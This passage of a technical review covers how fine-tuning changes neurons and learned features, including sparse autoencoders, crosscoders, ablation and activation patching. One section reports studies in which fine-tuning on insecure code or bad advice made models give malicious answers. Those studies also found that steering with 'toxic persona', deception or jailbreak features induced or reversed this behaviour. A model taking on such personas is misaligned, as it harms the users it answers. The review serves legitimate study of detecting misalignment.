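In the same study, probes identified a word's sense with 91.1% accuracy from the neurons selective for sense, but with only 41.9% accuracy, close to chance, from the other neurons. Probes could still identify the word's form from those other neurons with 85% accuracy. The form of "bank" can therefore be spread across many more neurons than its sense as a place that lends money, and fine-tuning on financial text might change how widely one is spread without changing the other.

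### Active units and important units

A layer that is highly concentrated after fine-tuning may already have been concentrated before, so measuring it only afterward doesn't show that fine-tuning concentrated it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found neurons in many openly available transformers that were highly active across a wide range of tasks. Removing an extremely small subset, which they call keystone neurons, made the models collapse. Pre-training had largely determined which neurons these were, so most of this concentration existed before fine-tuning.

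The 20 most active units in TX-Ray's LSTM seem to have been less important, since removing them lowered the test score by only 1.43%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ji and colleagues looked for neurons active across many tasks and measured a general collapse, while the LSTM only had to classify reviews as positive or negative. But they show that a unit's share of activity doesn't reliably indicate how much the network depends on it.

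A large change in activity isn't a reliable guide to a neuron's importance either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) fine-tuned a language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This raised the model's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 0.027 to 0.150. Some neurons became much more active, but silencing one of them, neuron 890, left the score at 0.150, and silencing another, neuron 560, raised it to 0.152. This was a small study of one model, and other neurons may have compensated for the silenced one.

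Another approach is to set a model's weaker activations to zero and measure how many it can lose before its performance drops. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger instruction-tuned models could lose more activations than their base models could. That fits the idea that instruction tuning makes a model rely on fewer strong activations for each input. It doesn't show that the same few units dominate across inputs. If a different 10% of units were active on each text, activity would be concentrated within each text but could still be spread evenly over the whole dataset.

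Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured concentration over directions in activation space instead of units. They took the last layer's activations at the final token of many texts and calculated how much these varied along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If $p_i$ is direction *i*'s share of the total variance, the effective rank is

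$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Effective rank is similar to the effective number of units. Both formulas give 3 for three equal shares, while shares of 0.89, 0.06 and 0.06 give an effective rank of about 1.5 and an effective number of about 1.3. However, rotating a layer, as in the earlier AlexNet experiment, would change what every unit responds to without changing the effective rank. When effective rank falls, activity varies along fewer directions, but each direction may combine thousands of units.

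The strongest directions were neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. OLMo-2 7B answered 97.0% of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly. Without its ten strongest directions, it still scored 96.6%, but it scored 15.5% with only those ten and 30.8% with only the top 50. As with the LSTM's most active units, removing most of the activity had little effect, so the model must have been using information carried by much weaker activity.

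Li and colleagues also followed Tülu 3.1, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, through three stages of fine-tuning. The effective rank, which measures how many directions the model's activity spreads over, rose steadily while the model learned from example answers and then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded for answers that can be checked automatically, such as solutions to maths problems.

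After the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower effective rank reflects a narrower range of solutions, but they describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

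## Whether neurons or learned features are the right units to compare

A layer's activations are a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers can rank inputs by the activation of a single neuron or by a weighted combination of neurons, known as a direction. If arbitrary directions have top-activating inputs as clear as those of neurons, there is no obvious reason to follow neurons through fine-tuning rather than other directions.

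### Single neurons and random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two in image networks. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$, a neuron's top-activating images are those with the highest value at one position in the list. For a random direction, the researchers took a vector of random weights $v$ and looked for the images with the highest

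$$\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$$

Many of the images that most activated random combinations of units were also related in meaning, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units in the upper layers were no different from such combinations. In a later study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* tested the same claim by counting the concepts that had a matching unit, as judged by overlap (IoU) with marked regions. If any direction is as good as any other, replacing all of a layer's units with random mixtures of them should leave the count about the same. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the random rotation described earlier cut the count by 80%, and partial rotations cut it by less. The researchers repeated the full rotation ten times on each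 of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost concepts.

To see whether a network could learn from the rotated activations, the researchers froze the lower layers of a scene network and retrained the upper ones from random weights. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. The upper layers therefore did not need neurons that matched concepts people can name.

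The two findings are compatible because a list covers only the highest activations, while the overlap score covers the whole dataset. Suppose neuron A outputs 10 for dogs, neuron B outputs 10 for wheels, and both output zero for everything else. One possible rotation replaces them with

$$r_1=0.8A-0.6B \qquad\qquad r_2=0.6A+0.8B$$

A dog gives $r_1$ a value of 8 and $r_2$ a value of 6, while a wheel gives them −6 and 8. The top-activating images for $r_2$ are all wheels, so its list looks as clear as B's. But dogs come next in the ranking, and if they exceed the threshold, $r_2$'s overlap with "wheel" falls. The researchers found a mixture like this, whose top image patches consistently showed heads but whose overlap with "head" over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's.

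Szegedy and colleagues' result means that a clear list of top-activating inputs isn't evidence that a neuron is a special direction. In the rotation test, though, the neurons in these networks matched labelled concepts much better than random directions did. The test counts each concept once, so fifty directions that all matched "sky" would add only one to the total, and it can't count concepts the dataset doesn't label. Both studies compared neurons with random directions, so some carefully chosen directions might still be better than either.

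### More concepts than neurons

Researchers began to look for such directions because so many neurons are polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes one explanation, called superposition. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. To represent more concepts than that, the network can use directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes some interference between them.

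Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent dogs, violins and waterfalls. It could place them 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{dog}}=(1,0)\qquad \mathbf{u}_{\text{violin}}=(-0.5,\,0.87)\qquad \mathbf{u}_{\text{waterfall}}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

A photograph of a dog gives the activations (1, 0). Its values along the three directions are 1 for dogs and −0.5 for both violins and waterfalls. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the next layer can detect the dog without interference. If the photograph contains a dog and a violin, the activations sum to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts measure 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when each concept is rare, because few then occur together.

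In this example, the first neuron has its lowest activations for violins and waterfalls, so a list of its lowest-activating inputs would mix the two. The second neuron has its highest activations for violins and its lowest for waterfalls. Neither neuron represents a single concept, and a random direction would be no better, but each of the three chosen directions represents one. If real networks work like this, researchers should compare those directions before and after fine-tuning, provided they can find them.

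### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that searches for these directions without labels. It learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the simple version described in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, an encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into feature activations $\mathbf{c}$, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

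$$\mathbf{c}=\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})\qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{M}^{\top}\mathbf{c}$$

Each row of the matrix $\mathbf{M}$ is the direction of one learned feature, and there are many more rows than neurons. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a chosen weight $\alpha$. This sparsity penalty pushes most feature activations to zero for any one input.

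If the rows of $\mathbf{M}$ are the three directions in the earlier example and $\mathbf{b}$ is zero, a strong response to a dog, (3, 0), gives 3, −1.5 and −1.5. After the ReLU, only the dog feature is active, at 3. The decoder multiplies the dog feature's direction by 3 and recovers (3, 0) exactly. The autoencoder has replaced two hard-to-interpret neurons with three easy-to-interpret features. In practice, it has to learn the directions from the activations alone, and the reconstruction is never perfect.

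The equations assign each feature a number, but researchers still name features mainly by looking at their top-activating inputs, which has the same problems as it does for neurons. A feature may respond to something else at lower activations, and its top-activating inputs may change with the probe dataset. A feature's activation is also an estimate from the autoencoder, whereas a neuron's activation is part of the network's own calculation.

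### Crosscoders

An ordinary autoencoder is trained on one model, and its dictionary may not suit another. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe a version, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues in 2024, that compares a base model with its fine-tuned version. It reads both models' activations for the same text and reconstructs them as

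$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x)=\mathbf{b}^{m}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{m}$$

Here *m* stands for either the base model or the fine-tuned one (ft), and $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature *j* for input *x*, which is the same for both. Each feature has two decoder directions, $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}$. The vectors $\mathbf{b}^{m}$ are constants. Training minimises the reconstruction errors for both models plus a sparsity penalty:

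$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2+\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2\right)$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero length. The relative decoder norm measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2-\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}\|_2,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2\right)}\right)$$

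Minder and colleagues call a feature base-only if $\Delta_j$ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only (here, fine-tuned-only) if it is at least 0.9. A feature with a length of 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model scores 0.95 and counts as fine-tuned-only. With lengths of 2 and 1, it scores 0.75 and falls in none of the three groups. The chat model they studied had larger activations overall, which raised the scores of shared features.

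A crosscoder feature has one activation per input, shared by both models, so it has a single list of top-activating inputs. Comparing the models means comparing the feature's decoder directions. Having one list makes it easy to name a feature but hard to tell whether its response changed. Suppose fine-tuning makes a direction that responded to dogs respond to waterfalls instead. The crosscoder could learn a base-only feature for dogs and a fine-tuned-only feature for waterfalls, and the lengths of their decoder directions alone would not reveal that both features use the same direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

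### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues also found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look as if fine-tuning had created it.

In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The penalty then removes the base direction altogether. As a simplified example, suppose the feature's activation is fixed at 1, and its true strength is 2 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model. For each model, training chooses a length *n* that minimises

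$$(s-n)^2+\lambda n$$

where *s* is the true strength and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The best length is $s-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, the fine-tuned direction gets a length of 1.5 and the base direction gets zero. The relative norm is 1, so the feature counts as fine-tuned-only, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

The second way is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept between separate features. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 when its activation is 1. The crosscoder could instead learn one base-only feature and one fine-tuned-only feature, each with a length of 1 and active on the same inputs. Their combined penalty is also 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and fine-tuned-only features that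 pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both problems, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|_2^2$$

They do the same for the fine-tuned model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To separate the two causes, they repeat the test on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and on the part it misses. A shrunken feature should appear in the part the crosscoder misses, and a decoupled one in the reconstruction.

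Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the fine-tuned model, but most failed the test. The researchers then replaced the penalty on length with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training is less likely to shrink weak directions. It is also less likely to split a concept, because two features would use two of the available places. Most of the fine-tuned-only features in this version passed the test.

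The relative norm also became a better guide to which features mattered. The researchers added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own on nine tokens near the start of each response. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the half with the highest relative norms was not the more useful one.

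Some of the BatchTopK features had specific meanings. One activated at 57.1 when a user asked the model "When were you scared?" but only at 15.7 for "When are people scared?", which suggests it responds to questions about the model's own experience. Another responded to a remark about disliking French people but not to a request for bomb-making instructions. This rules out a broader label, such as "harmful requests", that a list of top-activating inputs might have supported.

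About 40% of the fine-tuned-only features activated mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. Ordinary web pages don't contain these markers, so researchers who probe with only web text could miss what many of these features respond to.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used learned features to investigate an unexpected effect of fine-tuning called emergent misalignment. Other researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on subjects such as health or car maintenance.

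They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens. It had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any one token. They then applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. For each feature, they calculated the change in average activation on 44 test prompts:

$$\delta_j=\overline{c_j}^{\,\text{after}}-\overline{c_j}^{\,\text{before}}$$

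They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the original model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token. They selected the ten features that caused the most misaligned answers while keeping the share of incoherent answers at or below 10%. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment.

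The researchers only then named the ten features, using their top-activating examples in web pages and chat logs and the vocabulary tokens closest to their directions. Feature 10, the most effective, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and, in chats, on prompts for a model to play a character without ethical limits. They called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

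The name depends on both datasets, because the web examples alone could suggest a feature for offensive speech, while the chat examples point to a character that the model adopts. The most strongly activating tokens were often not the ones that seemed relevant, so the name describes whole passages better than single tokens. Other features have less informative descriptions, such as feature 401's "mixed-genre textual corpus", which gives little idea of what the feature responds to, although steering with it caused misaligned answers.

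The change in feature 10 separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. The feature's activation was already detectably higher when 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad examples reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject.

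Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model had learned various personas during pre-training and that fine-tuning made some of them more active. If so, the feature would represent the same concept in both models but be more active after fine-tuning. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't directly test whether the concept stayed the same. The 44 prompts were used to measure how strongly the feature responded in each model, and nobody compared its top-activating documents before and after fine-tuning. The steering results do suggest that the direction had a similar effect in both models.

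The ranking also selected only features whose activity increased. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined both increases and decreases in four open-weight models. Training on harmful examples strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates. These results extend the finding beyond GPT-4o and suggest that a search limited to increases would miss part of the change.

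### Similar activations, different features

A layer's activations can look almost unchanged by one measure while its features change a great deal. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned Google model, on four tasks. It then compared the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on held-out examples, first directly and then after passing both through the same autoencoder, which Google had trained on the original model. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training, using the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 features.

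| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Maths word problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The last task had only 50 training examples, compared with 2,000 for the others, which may be why its features changed least.

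A cosine similarity of 0.96 is a larger change than it sounds. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of *c*, the length of the difference between them, relative to their own length, is

$$\sqrt{2-2c}$$

If the cosine similarity between a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning is 0.96, fine-tuning may have moved the activations by about 28% of their length. The similarity can also be high because some of the activations never vary. Suppose the first neuron in a layer outputs 10 for every input, and fine-tuning changes the layer's activations on one input from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.99, although everything that distinguishes this input from others has changed.

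Feature similarity can exaggerate a change. These autoencoders set any feature below a learned threshold to zero, so if the threshold is 1, a small drop from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off. Researchers would need a baseline to judge whether a similarity of 0.557 is unusually low. They could get one by adding random changes to the original activations, equal in size to those from fine-tuning, and measuring how far feature similarity falls. If it also fell to about 0.56, the low figure would reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity rather than anything particular to fine-tuning.

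The paper also identifies which features changed. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, shifts the original activations along them, and records which features switch on or off. A language model then groups the affected features using existing descriptions. In layer 22, features for computer code were the largest group after training on sentence inference and on maths, neither of which involves programming. The paper concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to its task. However, the code features numbered only four of ten for sentence inference and five of twenty for maths, and the paper does not compare these shares with the share of code features in the whole dictionary.

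The evidence is even weaker for a second conclusion, that safety training affects early layers more than other training does. Refusal training affected 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, but the procedure examined the ten most affected features for each direction that stood out. Three directions stood out in layer 7 and one in layer 22, so the totals reflect the number of directions, not how many features changed.

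The size of the dictionary also affects the results. For the tool-calling task in layer 22, 42.5% of affected features were classified as unrelated to any of the model's main abilities when the dictionary had 16,384 features, compared with 12% when it had 262,144. The paper suggests that small dictionaries combine several concepts in one feature. Researchers studying neurons don't have to choose a dictionary size, because the network's design fixes the number of neurons.

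### Old features after a new task

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network that seems to have forgotten a concept still contains it. They trained a convolutional network on one set of image classes and then on another, using four training methods, three of them designed to limit forgetting. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy on the first five classes fell from 93.3% to 66.9% after the network learned the other five.

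They trained an autoencoder on the network's activations after the first task and kept it fixed. When they applied it to activations from the later network, many old features seemed to have disappeared. They then learned a linear translation from the later activations, $\mathbf{h}'(x)$, back to the earlier ones, $\mathbf{h}(x)$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{W},\mathbf{b}}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left\|\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}'(x)+\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{h}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

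The researchers built the translation using training images from the first task and tested it on other images from that task. It recovered many of the missing features. With Learning without Forgetting, a method for limiting forgetting, and a set of 40 classes from a larger collection, almost none were still missing. Much of the apparent loss was therefore a rearrangement of the layer.

Filus and colleagues also compared the nine top-activating images for selected features before and after the second task, using translated activations for the later network, and show eight examples. A penguin feature still had penguins at the top of its list, and a feature for brown, furry objects still had those. For several features, some of the same photographs appeared in both lists. A feature for plants, water and bison changed slightly, and its new top images included a girl in a sombrero. It was active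 on 76 images before the second task and on 77 after translation.

This comes closer than the other two studies to comparing top-activating inputs for learned features. But the researchers chose the examples as illustrations and give no overlap score. They also trained the translation to reproduce the earlier activations, so the top images should match if it succeeds. The matching lists show that the later layer still contains enough information to reconstruct the old features, but not that the later network still uses them in the same way. The fall in accuracy suggests that the network's original classifier could no longer use some of that information.

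The definition of a lost concept is also very strict. A feature counts as lost only if translation fails to restore it and a classifier trained to detect it has an F1 score of exactly zero. No feature met this standard, but one that counted as recoverable had an F1 score of only 0.28. A useful control would be to translate activations from a network that had never learned the first set of classes. If its top images matched just as well, the match would reflect general visual information, not knowledge retained from the first task.

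### Does the old dictionary still fit?

All three applications used an autoencoder trained before the fine-tuning under study. Its weights stay the same, so any change in a feature's activation must come from the fine-tuned model. But the feature may no longer have the same meaning, and the dictionary may not cover everything the fine-tuned model represents.

A fixed dictionary can miss a concept learned during fine-tuning. Suppose a layer has three neurons, but the dictionary's directions for dogs, violins and waterfalls use only the first two. If fine-tuning changes the activations for a photograph from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 2), the third neuron carries new information. The dog feature still has an activation of 3 and the others are still at zero, so the feature similarity is 1 and the change appears only in the reconstruction error.

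The old dictionary can also make an old concept look different. Suppose fine-tuning instead rotates the whole layer by 60 degrees in the plane of the first two neurons, and the next layer adjusts to match. A dog that used to give (3, 0, 0) now gives (1.5, 2.6, 0). In the old dictionary, the new vector activates both the dog and violin features at 1.5, although the network still represents the dog as clearly as before. A linear translation would correct this error, but it could also hide a real change by recreating features that the network no longer uses.

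Wang and colleagues considered a fixed autoencoder reasonable because their fine-tuning was brief and earlier work had found that autoencoders trained on base models transferred well to instruction-tuned models. They note that longer fine-tuning might require a crosscoder. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses a similar method but does not report how well its autoencoders reconstruct the fine-tuned activations, so poor reconstruction could partly explain the low feature similarities.

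Researchers can check the fit by running the same inputs through both models and calculating the share of variance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct:

$$\text{unexplained share}=\frac{\sum_x\|\mathbf{h}(x)-\hat{\mathbf{h}}(x)\|_2^2}{\sum_x\|\mathbf{h}(x)-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{h}}(x)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation vector. If the share rose from 20% in the base model to 50% in the fine-tuned one, the features would miss much of what the fine-tuned layer does. A small increase would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a few missing directions can affect behaviour without adding much variance. Crosscoders need the same check. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models, measured over full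 responses, as the part it reconstructed.

Even with a good reconstruction, researchers have to test whether each feature has kept its meaning. They can list its top-activating inputs in both models on the same probe dataset, as they would for a neuron, and also sample inputs that activate it less strongly. They could do the same for random directions. If random directions kept their top-activating inputs as often as neurons and learned features did, the result would show that the layer as a whole had changed little, not that fine-tuning had preserved the neurons and features in particular.

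## Whether a changed unit explains changed behaviour

After fine-tuning, a unit that affects the output can have new top-activating inputs without being the cause of the model's new behaviour. The unit may affect the output just as it did before, and the new behaviour may come from the many other units that changed during the same training. Nanfack and colleagues found that fine-tuning can alter a unit's top inputs while leaving the network's outputs almost unchanged.

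### Ablating, restoring and inserting

Each claim in the argument needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's top inputs changed | Rank the same probe dataset in both models | The lists differ by more than the baselines |
| The unit affects the new behaviour | Switch the unit off in the fine-tuned model | The new behaviour weakens |
| The new behaviour depends on the unit's change | Give the unit its old activations in the fine-tuned model | The old behaviour returns |
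| The unit's change is enough to produce the new behaviour | Give the unit its new activations in the base model | The new behaviour appears |

Ablating a unit shows only whether the fine-tuned model uses it. For example, when Rethmeier and colleagues pruned units from their fine-tuned LSTM, a drop in the score could have come from losing something a unit had already learned to do in pre-training.

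To test the change itself, researchers can swap activations between the models, which is a form of activation patching. They run one model on a text and record the unit's activation at each token. They then run the other model on the same text, with the recorded activations in place of its own. If $B$ is a measure of behaviour, such as how toxic the model's text is, the results can be written as shares of the total effect of fine-tuning:

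$$\text{inserted share}=\frac{B_{\text{base}}-B_{\text{base}}^{\text{new}}}{B_{\text{base}}-B_{\text{ft}}}\qquad\qquad \text{restored share}=\frac{B_{\text{ft}}^{\text{old}}-B_{\text{ft}}}{B_{\text{base}}-B_{\text{ft}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{base}}^{\text{new}}$ is the score of the base model with the unit's new activations, and $B_{\text{ft}}^{\text{old}}$ is the score of the fine-tuned model with the unit's old activations. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the toxicity score from 0.50 to 0.20. If the new activations lower the base model's score to 0.44, the inserted share is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. If the old activations raise the fine-tuned model's score to 0.35, the restored share is 0.15/0.30, or 50%.

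The two shares can differ because the effect of one unit can depend on others. Suppose the base model has two units, either of which can make it produce an insult, and fine-tuning silences both. Silencing one of them in the base model changes nothing, because the other still triggers insults, so the inserted share is 0%. Reactivating one of them in the fine-tuned model brings the insults back, so the restored share is 100%. If an insult required both units, the inserted share would be 100% and the restored share 0%.

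Neither experiment shows where the change began. A unit may have new activations only because the outputs of earlier layers have changed. Swapping activations also leaves the outgoing weights unchanged, so it can't detect a unit that responds to the same inputs but has a new effect on the next layer. Steering, as in the experiments with persona features, is a related test, but researchers choose how much to add, and this may be more than fine-tuning added.

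### Selective units and overall accuracy

If a unit's top-activating images all show one kind of object, it seems natural to assume that the network needs the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this assumption. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

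$\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 8 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and in the later layers the two measures were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units, or on the inputs that excite a unit most, may be misleading.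 They added that the result might not extend to selectivity for features such as wheels or fur, which they had not measured.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated this kind of ablation but measured accuracy separately for each class. One unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes had beds in its top-activating images. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

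Both results can hold because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing a less selective unit that adds one point to each of 300 classes would lower it by 0.8 points, so that unit would seem far more important. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy and more damage to the worst-affected class.

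When a unit is removed, the largest accuracy loss among the 365 classes is partly due to chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. But the worst-affected classes lost less accuracy when the researchers removed random directions instead of units. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed, using the unit's overlap with labelled concepts. It was right for 38.7% of units in networks it was not trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the classes.

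A test of a changed unit should therefore measure the behaviour that its new top-activating inputs suggest. If those inputs change from dogs to waterfalls, accuracy on waterfalls is more informative than accuracy over all scenes. Even then, some units may turn out not to matter. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, found that some units were important for most classes, some for a few, and some not at all.

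Removing a single unit can also understate its importance, because other units may do the same job. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many units together. In the scene network, removing the five units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues chose the important units by how much accuracy fell when each was removed, so part of the difference comes from the selection.

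Ablation after training also can't show whether a network needed its units to become selective while it was learning, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity was important in the first epochs of training. A unit's new response could likewise help a model during fine-tuning but no longer matter by the end, when researchers usually test it.

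### Descriptions tested by intervention

The same gap between what activates a unit and what the unit does affects descriptions written by language models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They drew them at random from about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's own account put the number at just over 1,000.)

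They began by observing the neurons. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. Only 64% of these words and phrases activated the neuron, a figure the paper calls precision. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and only 50% of those fitted the description, which the paper calls recall. The two terms were swapped for the "snowy mountain" unit because its activity was used to predict the concept, whereas here the description is used to predict the activity. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a class on Wednesday, but it was inactive on "Thursday" in another sentence and active in one about Philadelphia.

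These descriptions were still informative, with an F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. Descriptions with these errors can get high simulation scores, because simulation scoring is poor at detecting descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". If one text fragment in 1,000 contains "2001", testing the description on five random fragments has about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake.

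Huang and colleagues then gave GPT-2 XL texts such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced a neuron's activation with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from that neuron, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The score is the share of text pairs for which the output changes as predicted.

Because many neurons had similar descriptions, the researchers tested groups of them on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses, time expressions and places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They chose which neurons to change in three ways: by their descriptions, at random, and by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences. Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their activations did much better than either.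 In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely produced 80% of the effect.

The activations therefore contained useful information that the descriptions had missed. This is evidence against descriptions based mainly on a neuron's strongest activations, but not against using activations at all. The researchers also found no task in which changing just one neuron changed the output as predicted, which makes single-neuron explanations less plausible.

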